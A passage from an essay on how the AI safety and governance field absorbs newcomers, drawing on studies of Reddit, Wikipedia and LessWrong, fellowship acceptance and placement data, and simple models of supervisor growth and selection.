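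Finally, ideas change as people retell them. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, ranks ways of spreading a message by how much of the original survives, from the game of Telephone, where very little does, to a forwarded email, which arrives as an exact copy. The main risk it describes is that a slogan or short news item will leave out most of effective altruism's many nuanced and interdependent ideas, rather than that people will fail to receive the message. In AI governance, a proposal to license companies that train models above a certain size could turn into a proposal to ban large models, and then to ban AI. The Centre's *Models of Community Building* includes a model that separates how aware people are of a set of ideas from how well disposed they are towards it, and a garbled version can raise awareness while lowering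 goodwill.

The fidelity model suits ideas that are already right, but a perfect copy of a wrong idea preserves the mistake. If Lena, the labour lawyer from the earlier example, changes half of a proposal for protecting whistleblowers when she retells it, an insider may think she has distorted it when she meant to correct it. But her legal training is the reason for inviting her.

### How fast newcomers become the majority

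If a community grows by a fraction *g* in a year and nobody leaves, it ends the year with 1 + *g* members for every one it had at the start, and *g* of those are new. First-year members therefore make up *g*/(1 + *g*) of the total.

| Growth in a year | Newcomers per ten older members | Share in their first year | Share in their first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9% | 17% |
| 30% | 3 | 23% | 41% |
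| 70% | 7 | 41% | 65% |
| 100% | 10 | 50% | 75% |

The middle rows correspond to the two growth rates that McAleese's counts suggest. Newcomers' shares are larger if existing members leave. If a fifth of the members leave in a year when the community still grows by 30%, newcomers make up 38% of it at the end.

These shares stay the same from year to year as long as the growth rate does. If experienced members write comments worth 7 points and first-year members write comments worth 5 (illustrative scores), the average at 30% annual growth is about 6.5, and it is still about 6.5 ten years later. Quality would keep falling only if growth kept accelerating or newcomers stopped becoming competent members. The fear that growth will ruin a community, rather than make it somewhat more tiresome to read, is therefore mostly a concern about its norms.

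### From Usenet to Reddit

People who fear that newcomers will lower the quality of discussion usually cite Usenet, a network of discussion groups that was popular before the web. Every September, new university students got access to it and annoyed the regulars for a few weeks, until they learned the customs or left. Then the internet provider America Online connected its customers, and new people kept coming all year. As Motherboard's *It's September Forever* recounts, a user named Dave Fischer declared that September 1993 would never end, and "Eternal September" became the standard name for the arrival of more newcomers than a community can absorb.

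The Usenet story is poor evidence that newcomers lower the quality of discussion, because nobody seems to have measured that quality before and after they arrived. Later accounts also disagree about whether America Online joined in 1993 or 1994. Fischer, quoted in Boing Boing (2015), remembers a vibrant world of serious discussion but attributes the memory mostly to "heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias". He adds that a clique can feel open and welcoming to the people inside it.

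Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate forums, offers something closer to an experiment. Its administrators used to subscribe every new user automatically to a list of forums. When they added a forum to the list, it gained many newcomers for reasons that had little to do with its members' recent behavior. This makes it easier to study the effects of growth, since a forum that grows by itself may have grown because it was already becoming blander.

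One of these forums was NoSleep, where people post horror stories. It had about 240,000 subscribers when it joined the list in May 2014, and twice as many within a month. Readers must treat every story as true, an unusually fragile norm that a newcomer can break by asking whether a story really happened, or just by telling the author "nice story". For *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed twelve participants, one of whom said the forum had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse", and found that it had survived the growth largely intact.

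Their interviewees credited three things. About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and used a private forum to agree on what to do. Ordinary members voted down offending comments until the site hid them. Software flagged obvious violations, put a reminder of the rules in the comment box and limited each person to one story a day. Kiene and colleagues offer these as propositions for others to test, and point out that people whom the surge drove away were hard to find; only one interviewee described himself as a former member. All twelve interviewees had joined by 2013, so none arrived in the surge, and the study does not show how many newcomers met the strict rules and gave up.

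*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed 45.7 million comments from ten forums, including NoSleep, that joined Reddit's default list in 2013 or 2014. It compared the year before each forum's surge with the six months around it and the year after that. The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes), used to measure how well members received comments, fell by about 0.35 points during the surge and then rose to 0.30 points above its old level. Comments with complaining phrases such as "shitpost" became slightly rarer, and the topics people discussed did not drift towards those of Reddit as a whole.

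This is weaker evidence that large communities can absorb newcomers than it first appears. A score that adds up votes can rise simply because more people are voting. Scores also rose steadily at Facepalm, a forum of similar size that Reddit never put on the list, so the later gain may have nothing to do with newcomers. The dip is more informative about their effect, because Facepalm had no comparable dip.

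Lin and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the complaint figures, which do not separate old members from new ones. Suppose 1.2% of comments in a forum are complaints before a surge of newcomers. After the surge, the old members complain twice as often but write only 40% of the comments. The newcomers, who have nothing to compare the forum with, complain in 0.2% of theirs. The overall complaint rate would fall to about 1.1%, even though the old members had become less happy.

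Panek, Harrison and Hou (2019) studied existing members directly, in a Reddit forum about women's experiences that also had a sudden influx. They found that newcomers displaced some existing contributors, but the effect was small. The passage of time and the 2016 American presidential election affected who stayed far more. The topics of discussion shifted only temporarily after the influx. One forum is limited evidence, but it suggests that the old members' unhappiness in the made-up example is not the usual outcome.

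It is harder to say what protected these communities. In the Community Data Science Collective's *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2017), Kiene's team welcomed Lin and colleagues' results as a test of its propositions and credited strong moderation and voting. But all ten forums that Lin and colleagues studied had voting, so there were none without it for comparison. Most moderated lightly. Scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators removed an unusually large share of comments, but the drop in complaints in those months was too small to distinguish from chance. On average, the forums seem to have recovered without unusually strict moderation.

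The clearest lasting change was in where people put their attention. Lin and colleagues linked users who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month, and found that as a forum grew, its members crowded around a smaller proportion of its posts. The change was steepest while a forum was still small. A research community would feel this even if every newcomer were excellent, because a good paper from an unknown author could go unread while everyone argues about the same three posts. (How voting and curation might correct this is a subject of its own.)

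All these comparisons with Reddit are limited because contributions are harder to judge in a research community. Anyone can see whether a comment on NoSleep breaks the pretence that the story is true, so thousands of ordinary members can enforce the rule with one click. But few people can tell whether an argument about thresholds for regulating AI models rests on an outdated estimate of computing costs. Votes on such an argument measure whether the voters like it, and if half the voters are new, that standard changes along with the quality of discussion it is meant to measure.

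### Wikipedia's defences

Wikipedia is a closer comparison, since its volunteers produce knowledge and argue over evidence. Its English edition grew from hundreds of active editors in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the quality of newcomers had fallen or Wikipedia was receiving them less well.

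Raters read the first edits of 100 sampled newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and judged whether each person was trying to help or to vandalise. As the total number of arrivals grew very fast, the share trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed about level. Dilution was therefore real, but the share of newcomers who meant harm or mischief had stopped rising before the decline began.

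Wikipedia's editors responded with stricter rules and faster tools. Some programs removed obvious vandalism automatically, and others queued suspicious edits for a person to reject with a click. These measures also affected well-meaning newcomers. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of them who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. It seemed to the raters that most of these rejections came from misunderstandings of the community's norms, which somebody might have explained.

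How newcomers were rejected also seems to have mattered. Wikipedia editors whose changes are undone are expected to raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did so, experienced editors who had undone the change by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while those who had used Huggle, the fastest of the tools, replied 7% of the time. Well-meaning newcomers whose edits were undone with a tool were also less likely to stay than those rejected in the ordinary way, though that estimate is very imprecise.

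This study is weaker evidence that Wikipedia's defences caused its decline than people often claim. Each half-year's sample had around 80 well-meaning newcomers, of whom about 20 survived in one sample and 9 in the next, so the direction of the fall is more reliable than its size. First-session rejections alone also can't explain most of the fall. If every newcomer who had an edit undone had left for good, and everyone else had stayed at the same rate as before, the rise in rejections from 6.1% to 18.2% would have lowered survival from 25.6% to about 22%, roughly a quarter of the fall that Halfaker and colleagues observed. The rest must have come from something else, such as later rejections, the deletion of whole new articles, complicated rules that put people off before anyone rejected them, or causes outside the study.

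Later work suggests that the process is more general. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) reports a replication on 769 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. The average wiki also rose, levelled off and declined. As it aged, its members undid more of the newcomers' edits, and fewer newcomers stayed. These wikis peaked in different years, so Facebook and the smartphone are unlikely causes. They also had too few bots for the team to test the effect of automated tools, so a wiki can follow the same path as Wikipedia without many bots. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's own newspaper, showed the same pattern across Wikipedia's language editions, which differ enormously in readership. The Collective's researchers say that nobody has a satisfying explanation. Communities may grow defensive as they age whether or not newcomers threaten them.

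A defence that drives away good newcomers can, over time, leave a community smaller and with a larger proportion of newcomers than before. A small model from Lin and colleagues shows why. If *c* people join each month and a fraction *p* of members leave, the community's size settles at *c*/*p*. With 100 arrivals and 10% leaving, that is 1,000 members. If harsher treatment doubles the rate of leaving, the community shrinks to 500, and the 100 people in their first month make up a fifth of the membership instead of a tenth.

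### LessWrong, arXiv and machine-written text

LessWrong, a forum devoted to careful reasoning, is one of the main places where people argue about AI risk, and a fair share of the posts there concern governance. After the release of ChatGPT, it had an influx of newcomers. Many came to talk about AI and had no particular attachment to the forum's standards of argument, and in 2023 its moderators became stricter with new users. This case most resembles what Corfield proposed, since the newcomers were interested in the right subject. But there is no study of LessWrong like the one by Halfaker and colleagues, in which raters judged rejected newcomers without knowing when they had arrived, so nobody can say how many of the people the forum turned away would have become good contributors.

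Before language models, moderators could spot a badly informed newcomer within a paragraph, and the work of writing a long essay put off most people with nothing to say. Now anyone can use a language model to produce twenty fluent pages in a few minutes, while a moderator needs as long as ever to find out whether they contain an idea. Machine-written submissions led both LessWrong and arXiv, the site where researchers in many sciences post papers before peer review, to change their rules in 2025 and 2026. In its computer science section, arXiv stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. This restriction affects AI governance heavily, because a newcomer's first contribution to the field is often a position paper.

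Machine-written text can harm newcomers who never use it. Suppose a forum receives 100 first posts a month, of which 20 are good. Its moderators accept 18 of the good posts and mistakenly let through 8 of the 80 bad ones, so about a third of the new posts readers see are bad. If 200 worthless machine-written posts also arrive and the moderators are equally careful, they accept 18 good posts and 28 bad ones, so most of the new posts readers see are bad. To get back to 8 bad posts, the moderators have to let through under 3% of the bad posts they receive, instead of 10%. Unless they find a better test, they can do that only by rejecting anything doubtful, including posts by people with unfamiliar training or imperfect English.

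Wikipedia's editors also faced this pressure in 2006, but vandalism is usually easy to recognize. A machine-written essay looks like the work of a keen beginner, so a rule against such essays easily excludes beginners too.

### What the remedies cost

Probation is the mildest remedy. A forum can review first posts before they appear, or limit how often new members write, as NoSleep did by allowing one story a day. This caps the damage any one person can do and gives them time to learn. It hardly bothers a patient beginner, but it does bother someone like Lena, who has practised law for twenty years and finds a volunteer half her age holding her first post for approval. She can publish elsewhere, so she leaves, while a student with nowhere else to go puts up with it. Probation therefore tends to lose the newcomers with the best alternatives, who are often the ones a community wanted when it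 decided to open. Moderators could vouch for such people in advance, but only for those they know, who are mostly people like themselves.

A gated forum admits only people who have already shown that they are competent. TAIGA, which Corfield built after What Future World?, was one. Researchers can share half-finished work there and speak frankly. Some people in policy need this privacy more than researchers do, because a candid public comment might embarrass them when they next meet a minister or a journalist. But outsiders cannot learn by watching, so a gated forum depends on some other place to train its future members. A forum that anyone can read but only members can write in partly solves this problem, but it gives up the privacy.

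Teaching newcomers a community's norms addresses the cause of those norms failing, and it discourages hardly anyone. Lin and colleagues mention earlier research on two beer-review sites, where newcomers gradually adopted the community's way of writing. Wikipedia tried to encourage this after its decline began. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, a pilot project to support new editors and introduce them to the community, with particular attention to underrepresented groups.

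Teaching newcomers takes up experienced members' time. Halfaker and colleagues cite research in which personal welcome messages were better than standard ones at keeping newcomers editing, and other research in which Wikipedia's mentoring schemes failed to reach most newcomers. Both findings would be expected if teaching works mainly through personal attention, which doesn't scale. If one established member in ten is willing to teach, each teacher has three newcomers at 30% annual growth, and ten when the community doubles in a year. Fellowships deal with this limit by selecting whom they teach, which a public forum cannot easily do.

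Written standards take less of anyone's time, since a newcomer can read them alone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that claims to make AI safer. Among other things, researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of each claim to its evidence, and have an independent team try to break any major result. A three-level scoring guide is meant to let readers check from a paper's text whether its authors followed the code.

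The code is about research claims, not newcomers, but two of its features are relevant to dilution. Its standards apply to a paper's contents, so an unknown author can meet them as well as a famous one. Its requirements also increase with the stakes. Someone with an early idea need only label conjectures as conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. The full set of duties applies when a company or government would rely on the claim to release a system or make a rule. A beginner can therefore take part before their work meets the highest standard, provided they don't claim that it does.

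Navaie's own pilot suggests that newcomers are not the main reason for low standards, because published work also falls short. He checked ten alignment papers for simple signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie did all the rating himself.

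The costs would still fall unevenly, because an independent researcher in Nairobi probably cannot pay another team to attack their results, as a large laboratory can. The code also suits much governance work poorly. Nobody can replicate an argument that a licensing regime would push AI development abroad, and registering a hypothesis in advance is of little use when the evidence is three historical cases that everyone already knows. A code for governance work would need other tests, such as whether the author has stated what would change their mind or has answered the best-known objection.

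Written standards also tend to become harder to change, especially for people who didn't write them. In 2005, Wikipedia's editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies, or 12%. From 2007, they accepted about 7.5% of a shrinking number of proposals, and newer editors were more likely to have their changes to existing rules undone. Many editors turned to writing essays on how Wikipedia should work, which others can cite but don't have to follow.

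## How many newcomers a field can train

A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can supervise, train and employ at a given time. Even newcomers who are well informed, courteous and quick to learn a community's norms, and so don't dilute its discussions, need supervision on their first projects and, before long, jobs. A forum can admit a thousand such people at once, but an institute with four experienced researchers cannot, because the time they spend on beginners' drafts is time away from their own work.

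Supervision, training places and jobs can each run short while the others are plentiful. To take made-up numbers, a field with training places for 100 people a year, supervisors for 60 and jobs for 20 can absorb about 20 newcomers a year. If a donor paid for another 100 training places, more applicants would be disappointed and the field would gain no more researchers.

### The shortage of supervisors

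John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, in the last quarter of 2025. He concluded that many talented juniors are entering AI safety but that organisations have too few senior people to develop them. Money alone does not remove this limit, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need hardly any supervision, usually people who are already experienced.

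They also rely heavily on references from people they trust. Teichman's interviewees learned more from having worked with a candidate than from credentials, interviews or even publications, and one complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships therefore also serve as long trials, although three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. This caution makes sense when supervisors are scarce and a bad hire uses up months of their time. But it also favours applicants who already know someone in the field, so a shortage of supervisors can keep a community from diversifying even if its members want it to.

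Interviewees said that governance candidates mainly lacked experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Reading teaches only part of this, so Teichman recommends placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of giving them policy projects to do in isolation. However, few of the interviews were about governance, and MATS presents the whole exercise as a synthesis of impressions.

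Policy experience may not take long to acquire. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people running leading organisations in the field, who said policy experience was hard to find but thought one to three years of it was plenty for someone entering an AI policy role. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* sets a higher standard for policy leads, who would ideally have worked directly with government, have a strong network there and have a record of turning technical research into usable briefings. A field could therefore train its own junior policy staff within a few years but still lack people to manage them.

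These accounts agree partly because they draw on the same few people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations had published about hiring by late April 2026, relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Its author, who had been around the field for four months, openly acknowledges gaps in the review. The largest is in governance, where there is "close to zero information" in public about what organisations need.

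### Fellowship places and acceptance rates

That review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. There are also roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, which by the review's best guess produce a few hundred graduates a year. Dewi Erwan, the chief executive of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety and governance, estimates that "two to three thousand people" work full-time on making AI go well. Fellowships may therefore produce almost as many graduates in a year as the field has workers.

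Even so, most applicants are not accepted. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, 17 received offers, as did 20 of the 373 who chose technical governance. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people appear in both counts.

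A programme's acceptance rate can fall without its standard rising. If 300 people apply for 30 places and 30 of them are good enough, the programme can accept all 30, or 10% of applicants. If the subject then gets into the news, 1,500 people might apply, of whom 60 are good enough. If the programme had grown to 60 places, it could accept all 60, or 4% of applicants.

Some people who follow these programmes think places have grown roughly in line with interest, so the standard for the last fellow admitted has barely changed, even if the best fellows are more exceptional than before. Pivotal, a research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Their view is a guess, but MATS's acceptance rates for 2025 and 2026 fit it.

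Others think that MATS fellows have got worse. One critic says half of a recent cohort could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS disputes this and points to rising scores on technical ability. Both could be partly right, since more MATS mentors now want people who can run experiments well, and fewer fellows work on strategy. A governance programme would have more reason to worry about this, because strategy is a large part of what its fellows come to learn.

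MATS's figures also complicate the claim that mentors are scarce. It accepted every would-be mentor for summer 2022 but only 27% of those for winter 2026. Either it thought most of the people willing to supervise would not do it well, or it lacked the money and space to use them. In summer 2026, when MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, the mentors ranked 189 applicants they might take. The size of the cohort limited the number of offers, so the 63 applicants who did not receive one went on a waiting list.

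Meanwhile, the April 2026 review reports that many research fellowships, and at least a few governance ones, accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met their requirements. If some programmes turn away people whom mentors want while others have empty places, part of the problem is matching applicants to programmes. The review suggests letting applicants who narrowly miss a place at one programme go straight to interviews at another. This would make better use of existing supervisors, though it would not add any.

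### Where fellows go afterwards

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides the broadest evidence on what happens to fellows. It covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including those run by MATS and GovAI, about 80% of whom were still working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

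The 80% figure is probably too high, because Clay found only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to list it. If his sample covered half of all alumni, and only half of the others had stayed in the field, the true figure would be 65%.

The 80% figure is also unlikely to apply to every fellowship. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates each year found work in the field, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people annually. A field of 3,000 would grow by more than half, and one of 2,000 by at least 80%, whereas the curve McAleese fitted to his counts gives annual growth of about 30%. Many of the graduates are probably students who do a short or remote project and then return to their degrees. Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, so his figure is weak evidence about the rest.

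Some fellows move on to another fellowship instead of a job. Overall, 11.1% of the alumni did this, including 10.2% of those from GovAI and 20.2% of those from ERA, a Cambridge programme. Clay considers this inefficient, because a repeat fellow may fill a place that a newcomer could have used. One reader thought it reasonable for some people to need six months to change careers instead of three. Fellows would also be likely to do this if fellowships were easier to find than jobs.

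The available jobs may not suit the people fellowships train. Most fellowships select for research ability, but GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. Clay also estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. People who think these companies are the main source of danger would see that as a drawback of the programmes.

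None of this shows how many people entered the field because of a fellowship. A programme that admits one applicant in twenty chooses people who might well have found a way in without it. Fellowships that place people directly in government are hard to assess for the same reason. Horizon, which places fellows in American agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved to full-time roles in policy and government. That is an excellent result, but Horizon chose people who wanted such careers and seemed likely to succeed in them.

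### Courses open to many more people

Courses can reach far more people than fellowships because they need much less senior time per student. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses, which it runs with a staff of 20. BlueDot trained 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It has raised $71 million and plans to grow to 50 staff within a year. Its 25-hour course on governing advanced AI is meant for technical people considering governance, early-career policy candidates, and policy professionals who want to learn about AI.

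A course of that length gives people context, which is all that some of them lack. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which covers the same 38 leaders as Barnes, BlueDot's courses come first in the list of recommended ways to prepare for a job. Several respondents thought that a course or fellowship could provide enough AI knowledge for someone with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. After a 25-hour course, a regulator can return to their job with a better grasp of AI, but a student still needs someone to teach them how to do the work.

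A 2025 job advertisement from BlueDot Impact gives a rough idea of how many people find jobs after these courses. BlueDot had trained about 5,000 people by then, and around 1,000 of them worked in what it calls high-impact jobs. BlueDot defined and counted these jobs itself, and some of those people would have got the same jobs without the course. The training may still have helped the other 4,000, for example by enabling a civil servant who never joins the AI governance community to recognise a bad AI bill.

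But the graduates who want to join the community mostly need a fellowship or a job, so a successful course adds applicants for both. Fellowships often advise rejected applicants to take a BlueDot course, which does little for those who have already taken one. BlueDot now awards grants to people who want to change careers or start projects, and has given $12.6 million so far. The grants help with living costs, but newcomers still need someone to supervise them.

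### How fast supervisors can multiply

A simple model shows why supervision can limit growth for years. Each senior takes on *k* new juniors a year. A share *p* of them become seniors after *D* years, and nobody leaves.

The people becoming seniors now started *D* years ago, when there were fewer seniors to take them on. If the number of seniors grows steadily at a rate *g*, there were *e*^(−*gD*) times as many then as there are now. For every present senior, the field therefore gains *pk*·*e*^(−*gD*) new ones a year. This has to equal *g*, so

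*g*·*e*^(*gD*) = *pk*.

If each senior takes on two juniors a year and a quarter of those juniors become seniors after four years, then *pk* = 0.5 and *g* is about 0.213. With continuous compounding, the field grows about 24% a year. Without the four-year delay, it would grow about 65% a year. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Juniors per senior each year | Share who become seniors | Years to become senior | Growth in seniors per year |
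|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 25% | 4 | 24% |
| Twice as many juniors | 4 | 25% | 4 | 35% |
| Twice as many juniors, thinner supervision | 4 | 12.5% | 4 | 24% |
| Faster training | 2 | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| Better juniors | 2 | 50% | 4 | 35% |
| Half as many juniors | 1 | 25% | 4 | 15% |

Doubling the intake raises growth from 24% to 35%, provided that supervision stays as good. If each junior gets half the attention and is half as likely to succeed, the field grows no faster than before and disappoints more than twice as many people. If the success rate falls by more than half, the field grows more slowly than before. Teichman's interviewees worried about this, saying that mentoring gets worse beyond a certain number of juniors.

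The larger intake also produces no extra seniors for four years. A funder who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come before then has little reason to pay for it, unless the juniors do useful work in the meantime. Many juniors do, but the model doesn't include their work.

Doubling the intake may also be harder than it sounds. If every junior needed supervision for all four years, each senior would supervise more than five at once in the starting case and more than nine after the doubling. Two new juniors a year is realistic only if most of them soon become fairly independent or leave. Research managers, who can help others do research without being outstanding researchers themselves, could allow the field to train more juniors.

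Assuming that nobody leaves also overstates the field's growth. If a tenth of its seniors left each year, growth in the starting case would fall from 24% to about 18%. Some departures are likely because AI companies and governments recruit experienced people, though a governance researcher who leaves to work for a legislator may do more good there.

### Recruiting people who are already senior

A field can avoid the delay by recruiting people who trained elsewhere. If the field in the starting case also recruits one experienced outsider a year for every ten seniors, its growth rises from 24% to about 31%. This helps immediately, as long as the recruits can soon supervise others.

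Several governance programmes now look for such people. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* (2026) is open to experienced professionals who want to move into technology policy from neighbouring fields. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, lists a diplomat who spent a decade in the British Foreign Office among the senior fellows in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026). Horizon has a part-time route for mid-career professionals. It was also recruiting people who could help American executive-branch offices with AI security "from day one", according to a notice that Opportunity Desk republished. Another advantage of placements in government is that civil servants and congressional staff do much of the supervising. The field does not have to train these supervisors, who know the institutions that governance candidates most need to learn about.

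It is less clear that the field's own organisations can absorb experienced people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience. Some had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 professionals had come to see continuing as unsustainable.

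Employers described getting many applicants, including 670 for one post, but some jobs stay open for months. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people a round who looked ready for the next stage. At another organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when it tried them out on real work. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about the same problem, so people who had an easy transition are probably underrepresented.

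Some employers also seem to misjudge experience they don't recognise. Five people involved in hiring described questions about applicants' values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended. A reader with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. MATS's interviewees, however, said governance candidates lacked government experience.

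Slow hiring can be worthwhile, but only if a bad hire would do a lot of damage. In a made-up case, a quick hire has a 20% chance of failing, and six more months of searching would reduce this to 10%. The longer search loses half a year of work for certain and prevents one failure per ten hires on average, so it is worthwhile only if a failure would do more harm than losing five years of work. That seems unlikely for a bookkeeper but more plausible for someone who will represent an organisation to legislators, since a careless remark could damage its reputation with them for years.

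### Selecting a few or admitting more

If supervision is scarce, selecting carefully is one of the best things a programme can do. In the model, choosing juniors who are twice as likely to become seniors raises growth as much as doubling the intake, without requiring more supervision. A programme that admitted everyone would spend most of its supervisors' time on people who were never going to continue.

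This argument holds only if programmes can recognise promising people. MATS tested its own ability to do so in one of the few detailed studies of selection that a training programme in this field has published. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. Application features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS concludes that applications may identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

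These percentages could be too high, because a formula with several variables, fitted to about 60 people, will match their ratings more closely than those of new fellows. They could also be too low, because only people who got in have ratings, and it is harder to tell them apart than to tell a strong applicant from a weak one.

The results of MATS's other checks are also mixed. In summer 2026 it used a language model to grade applicants against set criteria and combined the grades into a score. According to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026), mentors tended to agree with the score. Among applicants who reached the mentors' stage, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a 68% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen one whom they did not, compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to their choices. However, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection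 pipeline work?* (2026) found practically no relationship between the score and results on a work test designed by the AI company Anthropic. Only 87 people took the test, and they had already been through much of the selection, so the score could still have some value. These checks concern technical applicants. Selection for governance may be harder, since there is no obvious equivalent of a coding test for judging whether someone can win over a hostile committee.

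A reasonable selection process can reject many good applicants. Suppose that applicants' ability follows a bell curve, that application scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, and that a programme admits the top 5% by score. The people it admits will be well above average, but they will include only about a quarter of the most able 5%. Admitting the top 10% would raise that share to about two-fifths. The additional people would also be above average in ability, by about 70% as much as the first group.

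Critics are right that selection loses many promising people, though it works much better than chance, as its defenders say. These errors are a reason to expand when good supervisors are available, and to spend less effort ranking people whom nobody can reliably rank. They don't justify admitting more fellows than anyone can supervise, because juniors left on their own are less likely to succeed. A programme could set a minimum standard and choose by lot among the applicants who are well above it, which would also give people without connections a better chance.

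Ranking applicants finely takes a lot of their time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, including 13 on material for particular mentors, and not getting an offer. In its call for a later round, MATS (2026) estimated that applying takes one to two hours, which presumably covers only the first form. If 500 people each spent 22 hours competing for 25 places, the 475 who were rejected would have spent 10,450 hours in total, or about five years of full-time work. They might have learned something from applying, but most would probably have heard little about why they were rejected.

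### AI tools and the demand for beginners

AI tools are changing organisations' demand for junior staff. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they can see when machine-written code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept it uncritically, and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can judge what is worth doing.

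Hiring fewer juniors makes sense for each employer but could hurt the field. If organisations take on half as many juniors, growth in the number of seniors falls from 24% to 15% in the model. The effect appears only four years later, when employers look for experienced people and find fewer. An organisation that trains juniors anyway pays the whole cost, while its competitors can hire the people it trained. Funders are better placed than employers to pay for training, because they benefit wherever the trainees work.

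The interviews were mainly about people who write code, and governance could be different. A language model can already summarise a bill or draft a memo, and many juniors in policy learn by doing these tasks. It cannot attend the meetings where juniors get to know legislators' staff, and the interviewees expected work with people to become more important. AI tools might also let one senior supervise more juniors by catching ordinary mistakes before the senior reads a draft, but only if the juniors can tell good corrections from bad ones.

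The tools have already made hiring harder. Recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described CVs so closely tailored to the job that they could not be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss their listed experience on a call. When written applications become less trustworthy, employers have more reason to rely on recommendations from people they know, which outsiders are the least likely to have.

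## Choosing what a larger community should work on

Even if the field found supervisors and jobs for all its newcomers, it would still have to decide what they should work on. This means judging which questions matter most (prioritisation) and settling who works on which question (coordination).

A group can prioritise well but coordinate badly, or the reverse. Suppose five institutes each conclude, correctly, that the most urgent question in AI governance is how an inspector could tell what a data centre is computing. If all five then publish similar reports on it, they have chosen the right question but duplicated each other's work. Five other institutes might use a shared list of projects to avoid overlap, but spend all their time comparing the wording of company ethics statements and produce results nobody needs.

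People can also coordinate without agreeing on priorities. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap between the perspectives of groups concerned with AI risk, even though they disagree about many priorities and solutions. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about an AI system escaping control may both want outside auditors to get access to companies' models. They can split that work without settling which danger is worse. A wider range of aims therefore mainly makes prioritisation harder. Coordination gets harder mainly because there are more people, and 500 people cannot keep track of one another's projects through informal conversation.

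### Flynn's case for waiting

In 2017, Carrick Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and had been its main recruiter for over a year. He knew many more talented people who wanted to help than the field could use, and he published an argument about what they should do, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The most important questions about advanced AI are tangled. Nobody has defined the main concepts well or knows which methods would answer them.
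2. Very few people can turn such questions into ones that others can work on. Flynn called this "disentanglement research".
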